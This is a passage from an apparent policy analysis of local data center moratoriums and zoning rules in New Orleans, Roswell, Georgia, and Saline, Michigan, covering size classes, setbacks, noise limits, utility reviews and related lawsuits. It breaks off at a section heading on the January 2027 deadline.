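But commercial districts allow offices, and a local television report cited in Axios' *New Orleans City Council moves toward data center ban* described the project as a "prefabricated office building for computers." According to WWNO's *New Orleans City Council bans data center development for a year* (2026), the council worried that without a definition of data centers, a developer could apply under another use by calling the project "office space with computers."

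Some data centers already operate in downtown office buildings. Planning staff found online listings for four, run by Lumen, Cogent and Fogo Solutions, but could not reach the companies to learn their size or power use. WWNO had counted two in the whole city. Lumen told Axios that its facilities "aren't traditional data centers" but places where networks connect and customers keep equipment (Axios' *New Orleans to consider data centers' future within city*). A ban needs a careful definition because an operator and the city's planners can disagree about whether a site is a data center.

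### The vote of January 28

The council passed two motions, 6–0, at a special meeting. Council President JP Morrell and Jason Hughes, whose district includes much of New Orleans East, sponsored both. Motion M-26-62 directed the planning commission to hold a hearing on how to define data centers, which districts should allow them, and what standards to set for density, soundproofing and safety. Motion M-26-63 directed the commission to consider an interim zoning district that would bar the city for one year from licensing data centers or otherwise letting them operate.

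The council members had mostly decided against the project, and several against the industry as a whole. Morrell argued that New Orleans has limited land and very little industrial space, and that data centers strain the water supply and the grid. In a statement from the New Orleans City Council (2026), Lesli Harris objected that developers often put data centers in Black and Brown communities. Mayor Helena Moreno also opposed the project. According to WWNO, Morrell said the council was building a legal framework to block data centers outright.

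These statements could have hurt the city in court. Judges may ask, as in Minnesota's *Almquist* case, whether officials adopted a pause in good faith to study a problem, and a challenger could have argued that this council had announced its conclusion before the study began. WWNO reports that the developer, whose company was the most likely to sue, "pulled his zoning permit" within hours of the meeting, though the planning commission's director, Robert Rivers, had just told the council that the company had not applied for anything. The company planned to build in another parish instead, according to WRNO's *New Orleans City Council Bans Development Of Data Centers* (2026).

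Not every parish followed New Orleans. In St. Charles Parish, upriver, council members proposed a 12-month moratorium to allow time to write their own rules, then cut it to eight months. The shorter moratorium still failed, 3–5, on April 6, according to *Louisiana Moratoria* (2026), the companion list to Bommarito's survey.

### How the pause started before its ordinance

Motion M-26-63 could not create the interim zoning district by itself. The district amends the zoning code, so it needed a planning commission hearing and then an ordinance. The New Orleans City Planning Commission's *City Planning Commission Public Hearing Notice* lists the district as a separate case from the permanent rules. Without some protection in the meantime, developers could have filed applications for months.

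An interim-district motion from the New Orleans City Council cites an existing section of the zoning code that bars city agencies from accepting new applications or issuing permits that conflict with a proposed interim district while officials are considering it. A motion to study a freeze therefore puts one into effect during the study. At the end of April, *Louisiana Moratoria* recorded an active hold on permits, with the district still under review.

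This procedure avoids much of the trouble that the equal dignity rule causes elsewhere, because the rule that stops applications was in the zoning code before the council needed it.

However, the procedure leaves some doubt about when the pause ends. The agenda in the New Orleans City Council's *Special Meeting of the City Council* (2026) describes a one-year ban "from the date of adoption of this Motion," which would end on January 28, 2027. Planning staff wrote in July that the year would begin with the ordinance, although the restrictions had been in effect since the motion. *New Orleans council proposes ban on large data centers* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that the council adopted the temporary restrictions in August. A year from then would end in August 2027, and Axios also expected the pause to last until the middle of that year.

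The zoning code gives an interim district a one-year term and lets the council add 180 days by ordinance, according to the City of New Orleans' *Article 19 Temporary Prohibitions*. If the term began with the motion, an extended pause would end in late July 2027. If it began with the ordinance, the pause could run into early 2028, two years after applications stopped, and a developer might then cite *Schafer v. City of New Orleans* to challenge it. The council can avoid the question of when the term began by adopting permanent rules before January 28, 2027.

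### What the planning staff studied

In January, officials expected the process to take four or five months. On March 24, planning staff asked the commission for 30 more days. On April 23, the council passed Motion M-26-174, which gave the commission six more months, until October 23, for a larger study with other public bodies. According to the motion, the interim district would keep new data centers out in the meantime. The delay therefore had little effect on the city, but it would have mattered more to a developer with a site and a loan.

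Staff used the time to convene a working group, which met on May 13, June 17 and July 8. The New Orleans City Planning Commission lists participants from the permits and property departments, the council and its utility office, the electric company Entergy, and the Sewerage and Water Board. It lists no community representatives, though the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a local advocacy group, had suggested including them and asked staff in June whether the working group had any. At the staff's request, the Alliance sent a position paper, which arrived on July 16, five days before staff published their report.

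Staff concluded that the main effects of data centers are demands on utilities, which "are not traditional land use impacts at all." A small data center in an office tower makes little noise and uses limited power and water. Staff objected to such sites mainly because they employ few people, which means less activity on downtown streets. At the other extreme, staff cited Hyperion, a campus Meta is building in Richland Parish, in northeast Louisiana, that will use more electricity than all of New Orleans.

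The city's zoning code regulates matters such as building size, landscaping, noise and traffic. It does not generally allow or refuse a use based on the supply or price of electricity and water. A developer who needs a large electrical connection asks Entergy New Orleans whether it can meet the load. If the project needs a letter from Entergy, the permits department does little more than confirm that Entergy has provided one. Entergy has more spare capacity downtown and in some commercial and industrial areas than in residential ones.

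A zoning official could therefore apply every existing standard correctly and still miss the effect that worried residents most. The staff's solution was to keep the zoning permit but require utility reviews before a developer could apply for it.

### The council's own utility office

The New Orleans City Council regulates the city's utilities with help from its Council Utility Regulatory Office (CURO), while an elected state commission regulates utilities in the rest of Louisiana. The council can give Entergy New Orleans orders by resolution. In June, for example, two council committees discussed a resolution that would direct the company to change its billing for community solar power (New Orleans City Council, 2026).

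Under the staff's July draft, CURO, Entergy and the Sewerage and Water Board would each review a proposed data center before the developer applied, to determine whether the utilities could supply it. They would write their own review procedures, and the developer would include a statement of their review in the application.

*New Orleans Sewerage and Water Board Transferred To City Control* (Bridges, 2026) reports that a state law that took effect on August 1 gave the council oversight of the water board's projects, budgets and contracts. The council now has authority over zoning and all three reviewers. Few city councils have as much information about a project's electricity and water demand, or as much power to act on it.

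The draft does not specify what happens if a reviewer finds that the supply is insufficient. Staff wrote that the standards would ensure that CURO approves new data centers, but the proposed text requires only a review and a statement, and does not make a favorable finding a condition of approval. The council could still refuse the project after reading the statement.

Even if supply is found to be sufficient, Entergy might need to add equipment to serve a 20 MW building, and other customers could share the cost. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *AAE's recommendations for Data Center Guidelines in New Orleans* (2026) therefore recommends mandatory special rates for large computing loads. The council would set these rates as the utility regulator, so they would not have to be in the zoning code.

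### The July draft

The draft defines a data center as a room, building or group of facilities designed and used primarily to house, operate and maintain computer servers, networks or data storage, along with their electrical and cooling equipment. It covers cloud and hyperscale centers, data mining, and colocation centers, which manage equipment or data for several customers. The definition comes almost word for word from the interim zoning district, and staff then added four classes.

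| Class | Floor area | Power | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory | Up to 2,000 square feet, and no more than 25% of the main use's floor area | No separate limit | Allowed as part of another use |
| Small | Up to 20,000 square feet | Up to 5 MW | Conditional use in 16 of the 20 districts in the draft's table |
| Medium | Up to 100,000 square feet | Up to 20 MW | Conditional use in four industrial districts and one downtown district |
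| Large or hyperscale | More than 100,000 square feet | More than 20 MW | Prohibited citywide |

The accessory class is for server rooms that support another business. They could take up no more than 25 percent of the floor area or 2,000 square feet, whichever is smaller. A 4,000-square-foot clinic could therefore use up to 1,000 square feet, and a 40,000-square-foot office could use up to 2,000, or 5 percent of its floor area. A hospital or university campus that needs more space could seek approval through its institutional master plan, a separate process in the code.

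Small data centers could fill part of an empty office building or an abandoned strip mall. Medium ones would be limited to industrial land and a downtown district meant for large bioscience projects. Staff considered allowing medium centers in another downtown district because of the Plaza Tower site but decided against it.

All data centers would have to be at least 500 feet from residentially zoned property. In the industrial districts they would also have to be 500 feet from one another, and a downtown building could contain only one. The required distance from residential property would probably have ruled out a data center of any size on the MS Solar Grid Data site. The president of a neighborhood advisory group told the council that homes adjoined the property, and rezoning the company's two plots would not have changed the zoning next door.

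The draft also prohibits on-site power generation except as backup. This would block a data center that ran on its own gas plant, and also one that ran on its own solar panels, since the draft makes no exception for solar. Someone who met with staff suggested treating alternative energy sources as a separate use. Staff found no city that did this and cited a 2005 zoning interpretation that the type of energy source does not affect how the city defines a use.

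Backup generators would remain legal, although the Alliance had asked for controls on diesel and gas generation. The draft also has no decibel limit, though the council's January motion mentioned soundproofing. Applicants would have to estimate noise at the property line, power use, water use and traffic, and describe how to reduce the effects. Equipment would have to be indoors or behind masonry walls at least as high as the equipment. The draft requires the walls to hide the equipment from view, but they might also block some noise.

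The rule on expansion is stricter. An operator with conditional approval would have to seek approval again before adding floor space or using more electricity or water. Without this requirement, a company could win approval for a modest electrical load and later install more powerful computers in the same building.

### A building that fits no class

The draft defines a large data center as greater than 100,000 square feet "and consuming greater than 20 mw of power," so the ban applies only to buildings that exceed both limits. A 90,000-square-foot data center that draws 40 MW would fall into neither the large class nor the medium class. Its floor area would fit the medium class, but it would use twice the power that class allows.

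At 40 MW, this building would use about 444 watts per square foot, slightly above the 200 to 400 watts that Bommarito gives for very large data centers. Even at 400 watts per square foot, a data center larger than 50,000 square feet would draw more than 20 MW, so every such building between 50,000 and 100,000 square feet would fit no class. A 150,000-square-foot building that drew 15 MW would also fit no class, because it would be too big for medium and use too little power for large.

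The staff almost certainly did not intend this. Their report describes the draft as a ban on all data centers above the medium class and lists power as the impact of greatest concern. Changing "and" to "or" in the definition of the large class would fix the problem.

If the council adopted the text unchanged, the 40 MW building would meet the general definition of a data center but would have no row in the use table. The chief zoning official could treat it as an unlisted use and require another text amendment, as the city did with data centers before the pause. The developer would argue that the council had chosen which data centers to prohibit and had left this one out. The developer might well lose, but the city would again be relying on an official's interpretation, which the new rules were supposed to end.

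### The council's proposal of December 3

Axios reports that the planning commission discussed the draft in late July and seemed ready to approve it, but a procedural issue postponed the vote. Mckendry compares the council's later proposal with the staff's recommendation and does not mention a commission vote, so it is unclear whether the commissioners changed anything.

Hughes and Morrell then proposed a lower size limit. Mckendry reports that their rules would ban data centers larger than 80,000 square feet and allow none by right. Each project would go through at least four public meetings, starting with one in the neighborhood. The electric company and the water board would both have to give testimony on how much power and water the data center would need. The rules would keep the 500-foot distance from residentially zoned property. A joint council committee scheduled a hearing for December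 10, and the full council would vote later.

If the ban depends on floor area alone, it covers both the 90,000-square-foot building, whatever its power use, and the 150,000-square-foot building that draws 15 MW. But Mckendry mentions no limit on power. By Bommarito's figures, an 80,000-square-foot data center could draw 16 to 32 MW, and the top of that range is well above the 20 MW that planning staff considered acceptable for a medium center.

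If the council's text has no power limit, a 75,000-square-foot data center that would draw 30 MW can apply like any other. If the text keeps the staff's 20 MW limit for medium centers and bans larger ones only by floor area, the building fits no class. The proposal closes this gap completely only if it also bans all data centers above a stated number of megawatts. The council would at least learn about the 30 MW from the utility testimony before it voted, and it could refuse the project because no data center is allowed by right.

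The choice between 80,000 and 100,000 square feet, and whether there is a power limit, matters mostly for mid-sized buildings on industrial land. The limits are unlikely to matter to a company planning a campus like Hyperion, which the council puts at about 10 million square feet and planning staff put at 4 million. According to Morrell, New Orleans has little land for such a campus.

### Does defining data centers invite them?

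Some of the strongest critics of the January motions wanted no data centers at all. Morrell told them that "in order to ban data centers you have to define them," and that leaving a use undefined creates loopholes. His example was short-term rentals, which New Orleans began to regulate only after they had become common. The city was still defending those rules in August 2026, when it won in a federal appeals court.

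Osarumwense Adun, who had campaigned against the motions, replied that the council was "paving a pathway" for a data center after the pause. In this view, defining data centers in the code makes it easier for this council or a later one to permit them, because a developer has nothing to apply for if the code does not mention them. Angelle Bradford Rosenberg, who chairs the Sierra Club's Delta Chapter, asked why the council did not ban data centers outright and why it needed a year to study harms that researchers had already documented.

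Bradford Rosenberg also worried that a developer could use the appeals process to get around the pause. Morrell answered that city law requires an appeals process and that there was no backdoor. Under the council's interim-district motion, an appeal goes to the council itself, which has 60 days to approve or deny it, so a data center could get through only if the council voted for it.

Morrell was right that the city needed a definition. The chief zoning official's reading kept out a project described as a data center, but it offered less protection against one described as an office. The council could define data centers and still prohibit them in every district. However, it left room from the start to allow some, since Motion M-26-62 states that some uses in the category "could be permitted, subject to appropriate zoning controls."

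In January, Morrell spoke of blocking data centers outright. By July, the staff's draft allowed small ones as a conditional use in 16 districts. The December proposal would still let a developer apply to build one of up to 80,000 square feet. Adun's prediction has so far been more accurate than Morrell's, at least for small and medium data centers.

The city has good reasons to allow some data centers. Companies already run them downtown, and staff wrote that the amendment would bring existing nonconforming sites into compliance. A total ban would leave those sites out of compliance. It might also raise the problem that troubled Griffin's council, which believed that a city cannot completely prohibit a legitimate use. The city government kept a data center on the third floor of City Hall until Hurricane Ida. A contractor now stores the city's data in Baton Rouge, with backup in Shreveport.

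Under the old code, a developer had to persuade the council to amend the code, a decision planning staff describe as a matter of "legislative discretion." Under either proposal, a developer with a small data center could point to a district that lists the use and show that the building meets the written standards. The council could still refuse, but it would probably find a refusal harder to justify.

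Adun's concern about a future council is harder to address through wording. A later council could repeal a ban on large data centers with a text amendment, just as it could have used one to allow them under the old code. But it would at least have to repeal a written ban in public, whereas under the old code an official could have classified a data center as an office without a council vote.

The Deep South Center for Environmental Justice, which studies pollution in communities like New Orleans East, took a different position from the advocates who wanted no definition. It welcomed the pause but warned that "a moratorium does not equate to a solution," and it asked for permanent rules that keep industrial facilities out of residential areas. The 500-foot rule in both proposals would partly meet that request, but most of the residents who wrote to the planning commission in March wanted no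 data centers anywhere in the city.

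## Roswell, Georgia, and its repeated 90-day pauses

Roswell, a suburb north of Atlanta, initially paused data centers for 90 days, while New Orleans planned a one-year pause from the start. Roswell then needed more time, and by late June 2026 its council's agenda included a resolution to extend the pause to September 20, more than eight months after it began.

### The January resolution

On January 12, Roswell's newly sworn-in mayor and council unanimously adopted Resolution 2026-01-01, a "temporary emergency moratorium" on new data centers that ran to April 12. According to WSB Radio's *Roswell becomes latest metro Atlanta city to pause new data centers*, the Community Development Department would review the city's zoning and land-use standards and determine whether Roswell was a good fit for data centers.

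In those 90 days, Roswell's staff had to study an unfamiliar industry and help the council decide whether the city wanted it before they could finish drafting rules. The planning commission would then need to review the draft, and the council would need to vote on it.

The council had some reason to act before the study. WSB-TV listed six other local governments in the region that had already passed moratoriums, including Atlanta and DeKalb County, and a developer blocked there might have tried Roswell next.

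### A code that already prohibited data centers

Roswell's zoning code, the Unified Development Code, prohibits any use it does not list (Section 9.1.2.B). It did not list data centers, so on a plain reading they were prohibited. Staff still concluded that without a definition, the city could not say where data centers could go or what standards they should meet.

Staff can cite Section 9.1.2.B to refuse a permit, but the section doesn't help a council decide on a request to add data centers to the code. The council would have to set the districts, buffers and noise limit while one developer waited for an answer about one site.

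The prohibition was also open to challenge, because Roswell's code lists "computer or data processing" among its office uses. A developer could argue that a data center is therefore a listed use, to which section 9.1.2.B would not apply. Griffin's code had no such phrase when the city's council wrote that the code did not allow technological facilities.

Staff considered and rejected two close matches, "warehouse and distribution" and the office use that included "computer or data processing." Data processing makes sense in an office category if it means a payroll firm or a software company, where the computers support people at desks. In a data center, the computers take up most of the building, and office standards include little about cooling equipment or a row of diesel generators. The warehouse category fits the building's shell better, but its standards rarely cover that equipment either.

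Roswell's planning commission considered both of these uses in 2026. It approved a definition of "computer or data processing facilities," with changes, according to the minutes summarized in *Planning Commission Regular Meeting*. A narrow definition would limit the phrase to ordinary offices and rule out the developer's argument, while a broad one could strengthen that argument.

City staff withdrew an amendment on warehouses from the same meeting. A special meeting on April 10, two days before the moratorium's original end date, was also to cover the warehouse provisions, along with the use table for the city's employment districts. *Planning Commission Special Called Meeting* records that only the chair, Kitty Singleton, attended, and that she opened the meeting at 1:00 p.m. and closed it at 1:02 for lack of a quorum.

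### The April study

Staff completed their study in April, the month the first 90-day pause ended. They compared the codes of five nearby places and found no standard approach. Sandy Springs, for instance, leaves the decision to an official. Milton, a smaller city to the north, was also among the five. On June 15, its council unanimously imposed a 30-day pause on all applications to create or operate data centers, with the option to extend it by further votes, according to the City of Milton's *Council enacts 30-day moratorium on data center-related applications* (2026). The city attorney, Ken Jarrard, told the council that such a pause "would not be unusual" for a local government with zoning power.

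In the study, staff also estimated that a 134,000-square-foot data center would employ 35 people, while a warehouse of the same size would employ 134. The warehouse figure is exactly one job per 1,000 square feet, so it looks like a rule of thumb rather than a count from real warehouses. The gap is wide enough that a better estimate would probably still show more jobs at the warehouse. The data center figure seems reasonable compared with Bommarito's figure of 50 to 150 permanent workers for a hyperscale building.

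The data center would bring in more tax revenue, however, which can matter a great deal to a city. In Covington, which had also paused data centers in January, the mayor proposed canceling property taxes and relying on data center revenue instead, WSB-TV reported. A council that wants jobs on its limited industrial land should prefer the warehouse, but keeping household taxes down is a reason to choose the data center. The council has to choose between those goals itself, because the zoning code can only make either building easier or harder to approve.

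The staff received replies to its inquiries from Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and the Data Center Coalition, an industry association. The coalition accepts setbacks of 100 to 200 feet, less than half the 500 feet from residentially zoned property that New Orleans has proposed.

If the developer's 40 acres beside a subdivision were a square, 1,320 feet on each side, a 100-foot setback along every boundary would leave about 29 acres to build on, and a 200-foot setback would leave about 19. A 500-foot setback would leave only about 2.4 acres, and a 250,000-square-foot data center would need at least three floors to fit. But if the 500 feet applied only along the boundary with the subdivision, the developer could build on about 25 acres. A city can therefore require a much larger setback than the coalition offers without making a site useless,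 provided that it measures the distance from homes rather than from every property line.

### What staff recommended

Staff recommended dividing data centers into size classes and making the larger ones a conditional use. They also wanted wider buffers between data centers and their neighbors.

An applicant would have to submit a noise study and meet a limit near 50 dBA. Roswell's code currently allows 70 dBA by day and 60 at night. The night limit is the effective one for a data center, because its cooling equipment runs around the clock. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so a sound at 50 dBA carries a tenth of the energy of one at 60 and a hundredth of one at 70.

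Staff also recommended closed-loop cooling to limit fresh water use. This may make the noise limit harder to meet, because a system that does not evaporate water often gets rid of heat with large outdoor fans. A developer might have to pay for quieter fans, walls around the equipment or a bigger site, and the noise study would show whether those measures were enough.

Applicants would also have to disclose their demand for utilities. Roswell has its own water utility division, which could act on the water figures. The city has less control over electricity. The New Orleans council regulates that city's electric company, but a state commission, not Roswell's council, regulates Georgia Power. Roswell's council would know how much power a project needed before voting on a conditional use, but it could not decide whether the grid should supply that power or which customers should pay for new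 equipment.

Staff recommended that the fire department review any data center above 300,000 square feet or 7.5 MW. Exceeding either limit would trigger a review, which avoids the problem in New Orleans' July draft, which would have banned only buildings that exceeded both limits. The developer's 250,000-square-foot building would stay under the floor-area limit, but at 60 MW it would draw eight times the power that triggers a review.

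In practice, the power limit would decide nearly every case. At the 200 to 400 watts per square foot that Bommarito gives for very large data centers, a building reaches 7.5 MW at between about 19,000 and 37,500 square feet. The floor-area limit would add only buildings that draw less than 25 watts per square foot, such as a large shell that its operator has not yet filled with computers. That limit is still worth having because the fire department would see such a building before the equipment arrived.

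### From the study to a draft amendment

The planning commission discussed data centers in May for information only, without voting, according to *Planning Commission Meeting*. A recusal there left too few voting members to decide an unrelated rezoning, so the commission moved that case to a special meeting on June 4. The data center amendment was also on the June 4 agenda, but the commission unanimously postponed it to June 16, according to the minutes summarized in *Planning Commission Special Called Meeting*.

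Hoodline's *Roswell Doubles Down on Data Center Freeze as City Pumps the Brakes* (2026) reported on June 7 that staff planned to ask the mayor and council to extend the moratorium again because the commission had not yet made a recommendation. By then the study was finished and a draft existed, so the purpose of the pause had shifted from studying data centers to getting the draft through the approval process.

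The draft for June 16 would define data centers as a use and sort them by size into Major, Minor and Accessory. According to the agenda summary in *Planning Commission Regular Meeting*, it would amend three articles of the code and set buffers, maximum noise levels and minimum distances from residential areas. It would also address utilities, and the staff report raised concerns about data centers' water and electricity use. The draft covered the main subjects of the April study. Roswell's council had a draft to vote on less than six months after the first resolution, while New Orleans' staff published theirs in July.

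It is unclear what the commission decided on June 16. *Mayor and Council* lists a resolution for the late June meeting to extend the moratorium by another 90 days, to September 20, so the council had not adopted the amendment by then. The new end date is 251 days after the January vote. A single nine-month pause would have covered the same period with one vote, but the short terms made staff return to the council in public to explain why the rules were not ready.

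Each renewal would also make it harder to argue that the moratorium was "truly temporary," the condition in Roswell's billboard case, *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems*. A finished study and a written draft would help the city show progress, at least through the summer. That argument would weaken if the city then went months without voting on the amendment.

It is also unclear whether the council passed the September extension or has since adopted the amendment. If the pause ended on September 20 without new rules, section 9.1.2.B applies again. Staff could still refuse a data center as an unlisted use, and they now have a written study explaining why it is neither a warehouse nor an office. But if an appeals board or a judge disagreed, staff would have no noise limit, buffer or cooling standard written for data centers to apply.

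## Saline, Michigan, and the project in the township next door

The City of Saline and Saline Township are separate local governments in southeast Michigan, and each writes its own zoning rules. The township, a farming community of 2,277 people, refused a very large data center in September 2025, and the developer sued on September 12. The city had received no data center proposal, but on January 12, 2026, its council paused data centers for a year because the city's zoning ordinance did not mention them.

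### The township's refusal

Related Digital, an offshoot of the real estate firm Related Companies, wanted to build on 250 acres of a 575-acre tract of farmland north of Michigan Avenue. *Data Center Zoning Considerations*, a presentation for Michigan township officials (Anema, 2026), puts the project at roughly 2.2 million square feet and 1,400 MW, with Oracle and OpenAI as its users.

The land was zoned for agriculture, so the company asked the township to rezone it to I-1, its industrial and research district. The township board voted 4–1 against the rezoning on September 10. Treasurer Jennifer Zink said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan for long-range land use and that the fire department was not ready for it. She also argued that demand for data centers was regional rather than specific to the township, Planet Detroit (2025) reported.

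Related Digital's affiliate and the landowners sued two days later in Washtenaw County Circuit Court. Their main claim was exclusionary zoning, which means unreasonably shutting a legitimate land use out of a community. According to excerpts in The Sun Times News (2025), they noted in the complaint that the township had no data centers, no land zoned I-1, and no land marked for industry on its map of future uses. The company's lawyers called the industrial district "mere window dressing," as quoted in Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. In two further claims, the plaintiffs argued that the refusal was arbitrary and that it violated due process.

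### Michigan's rule against total exclusion

The exclusion claim has a basis in Section 207 of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006), which bars zoning ordinances and decisions that have the effect of totally prohibiting a land use for which there is a "demonstrated need," either in the community or in the surrounding area within the state. The rule does not apply if the use is unlawful or if the community has no appropriate location for it. Michigan has had such a rule since 1978, after many local governments had in effect kept out mobile home parks, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026).

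The word "effect" leaves a code that does not mention data centers open to an exclusion claim. A code that prohibits every use it does not list, as Roswell's does, excludes data centers from the whole community even though nobody voted to exclude them. The township's zoning had the same effect for a different reason. Anema writes that its industrial district would have allowed a data center, but the district existed only on paper. A community whose code does not mention data centers could weaken an exclusion claim by treating them as warehouses, but it might then have to approve them by right.

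The township might still have won, because "demonstrated need" is a vague phrase. Zink's remark about regional demand offered the township little help, since the statute also counts need in the surrounding area. David Landry, the lawyer who would have defended the township in court, told residents that the area could reasonably include all of Washtenaw County, and he thought the plaintiffs had shown a need.

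The Citizens Research Council is less sure. It thinks zoning that effectively prohibits hyperscale data centers might survive a challenge, though it notes that nobody has directly litigated the question. Data travels at nearly the speed of light, so a data center hundreds of miles away could meet local demand. Much of the outcome depends on whose need counts. Related Digital had a strong case if a technology company's need for a site with enough power is sufficient, because several 345-kilovolt transmission lines with spare capacity crossed the property. Its case was much weaker if people and businesses in the area have to need the facility.

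The township could also have argued that it had no appropriate location. Anema warns officials that "rural character" and a master plan will not protect them, and advises them to cite the limits of local infrastructure instead. In Saline Township, the transmission lines would have made that harder, but the fire department's lack of preparation would have helped.

### The settlement

Losing the lawsuit could have been expensive for the township. The plaintiffs' attorney warned that the plaintiffs might also seek money damages. Township attorney Fred Lucas mentioned a $50 million judgment against a northern Michigan township in another zoning dispute, an outcome he called rare but not impossible. On October 1, the board voted 4–1 to settle, with only Supervisor Jim Marion opposed. At least three members who had voted against the rezoning therefore voted for the settlement.

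The settlement took the form of a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enters as its own order, dated October 15. Sheldon, in *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward*, lists the main terms:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Use | A data center and accessory uses only, with no expansion |
| Setback | At least 75 feet from property boundaries and Michigan Avenue |
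| Noise | No more than 55 decibels at the property lines |
| Water | No high-water evaporative cooling |
| Land | About 200 acres of farmland, wetlands and open space preserved |
| Closure | A decommissioning fund of $5 million to $10 million |
| Fire services | $8 million, divided among three departments |

The developer also agreed to pay $2 million into a community fund, plus money for farmland preservation. Planet Detroit (2025) puts the farmland payment at $4 million, but the Citizens Research Council puts it at $2 million. The developer had offered $2 million and the board had asked for $4 million, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*.

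The 75-foot setback is smaller than even the 100 to 200 feet that the industry's Data Center Coalition accepts, but it is only a minimum, and the preserved land could keep the buildings much farther from some neighbors. The noise limit is stricter than the one the township was considering for itself. In June 2026, its planning commission reviewed a general noise ordinance with a limit of 65 decibels at the property line, according to The Sun Times News' *Ordinances Reviewed by Saline Twp. Planning Commission* (2026).

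On January 14, 2026, the township board rezoned the site to I-1, "as ordered by the Washtenaw County Circuit Court." It reversed the vote later that month. Landry explained that a court cannot order a local government to zone in a particular way, and that the project would proceed under the consent judgment regardless. ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026) describes the anger of residents who had hoped to put the rezoning to a public vote.

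The reversal may also have cost the township some legal protection. While the rezoning was still under review, Lucas said that having industrial land would help the township defend its zoning, according to The Sun Times News' *Saline Township reviews data center rezoning at special meeting*. After the settlement, he hoped the new industrial site would help against later exclusion claims. Now that the site is zoned agricultural again, the township apparently has no industrial land on its map, as before. If another data center developer claims exclusion, the township can point to the project already on Michigan Avenue, but that would not answer the same claim from a company that wants to build a factory.

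In February, Judge Julia Owdziej refused to let a neighbor, Kathryn Haushalter, intervene in the case. Haushalter's lawyer had argued that the judgment was void because it amounted to a kind of conditional zoning that the township's ordinance barred. The judge ruled that the case was closed and the request came months too late, Planet Detroit reported. No court decided whether the township's zoning had been exclusionary.

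### The city's one-year pause

The city council passed the moratorium unanimously. Council member Jim Dell'Orco cited the township's experience as a reason for it. Community Development Director Chris Atkin told the council that the city's zoning ordinance had nothing "directly related to these types of uses," according to The Saline Post (2026).

Mayor Brian Marl said the city had no parcel big enough for the project planned in the township. But in 2025, Fortune 100 companies had called the city about large parcels just outside its limits. They wanted to develop the land, have the city annex it, and use the city's utilities. On the day of the vote, Meerschaert (2026) reported in *Saline City Council expected to pass data center moratorium* that, according to Marl, nothing had come of those conversations yet.

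Annexation would bring such a site into the city and under a zoning code that did not define data centers. The one-year moratorium covers land within the city limits, so it would keep a developer from exploiting that gap. The city probably had some leverage even without the moratorium, because the companies wanted its utilities.

Because it is short of land, the city could also argue under section 207 that a 575-acre campus has no appropriate location inside its limits, which is one of the statute's exceptions. That argument would not work for smaller data centers. In Wixom, a city in Oakland County, a developer proposed three data center buildings totaling 519,400 square feet on 54 acres, less than a tenth of the township site. New Orleans' draft provides for far smaller data centers.

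Saline's resolution bars the city from accepting, considering or approving data center applications. It does not affect existing uses or approved projects, and the council can lift the moratorium early. Dell'Orco also wanted the city to think about battery storage and other businesses that might follow data centers into its industrial parks. Kalamazoo later addressed that concern in its own moratorium, which also stops applications for battery storage and cryptocurrency mining, according to Watershed Voice's *Kalamazoo City Commission passes one year data center moratorium* (2026).

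The resolution requires staff to study the law and present "a proposed plan for amending the Zoning Ordinance" or other city ordinances within the year. City Manager Dan Swallow described a more ambitious goal of presenting the ordinance language itself. He said the council could in theory extend the pause, "but you have to show that you've made progress" toward adopting rules (The Sun Times News, *City of Saline Passes Temporary Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). A draft ordinance would be better evidence of that progress than a plan, although a plan might satisfy the resolution.

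### Whether the resolution would hold up

Saline's council adopted its moratorium by resolution, but its zoning code is an ordinance. Michigan courts require an ordinance to amend or repeal another ordinance, so a developer could argue that the resolution never took legal effect. Atkin told the council that the city attorney had not reviewed the text and that staff had drafted it from other communities' resolutions. But he assured members that it was enforceable, according to Saline Summit's *Saline City Council Enacts One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers*. Other communities' use of similar resolutions doesn't show that Saline's is valid, since they could all have made the same mistake.

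The developer Raeden has already raised this objection against Gibraltar, a city of just under 5,000 people south of Detroit. Raeden applied to build a 100 MW data center at a former steel site in February 2026, and the city council adopted a one-year moratorium on March 9. In a federal lawsuit filed in August, the company argues that the moratorium in effect amends the zoning ordinance, and that nothing in the city charter permits an amendment by resolution, according to Baxtel's *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project* (2026). Brian Connolly, a University of Michigan real estate researcher, told Planet Detroit that moratoriums on new land uses tend to hold up in court, though cities can get into trouble if they extend them indefinitely. His view favors Gibraltar but doesn't address whether the city could adopt its moratorium by resolution.

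Other Michigan communities have put their moratoriums in ordinances or moved to do so. Fruitland Township's moratorium is an ordinance (*Article XXVIII Data Center Moratorium Ordinance*, 2026). Kalamazoo adopted a resolution in August, and its planning commission held a hearing in early September on adding the moratorium to the zoning code (Dunmire, 2026, *Kalamazoo works to add data center moratorium to zoning code*). Garfield Township also chose its zoning ordinance. Its planning director, John Sych, explains in Great Lakes Now that the state zoning law does not mention moratoriums, so a moratorium in the ordinance is more legally secure than a resolution.

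The objection is weaker against Saline than against Gibraltar or Wixom. According to Gibraltar's own fact sheet, the zoning of Raeden's site permits a data center. The City of Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium* (2026), also a resolution, states that the city's code already listed data processing as a permitted use in certain districts. In both cities, the resolution arguably took away something the ordinance allowed. Saline's code does not expressly permit data centers, so its resolution has less to suspend.

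The moratorium still suspends the steps that the zoning ordinance sets out for handling applications, and a developer could argue that only another ordinance can do that. The argument would be strongest for a project that staff might otherwise have approved as an office or a warehouse. The risk of a challenge seems low, because the city had no application in January and some developers would rather go elsewhere than sue. The Citizens Research Council says Howell Township's moratorium deterred a developer in that way. But Saline could easily have removed most of the risk by adopting the same text as an ordinance.

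The length of the pause also adds some risk. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who advises Michigan municipalities, said courts have generally accepted pauses of six months to a year, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* (2026). Bommarito, however, found no Michigan appellate decision that upheld one longer than six months. Saline's first term is at the top of Patterson's range, and an extension would exceed it.

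### The deadline in January 2027

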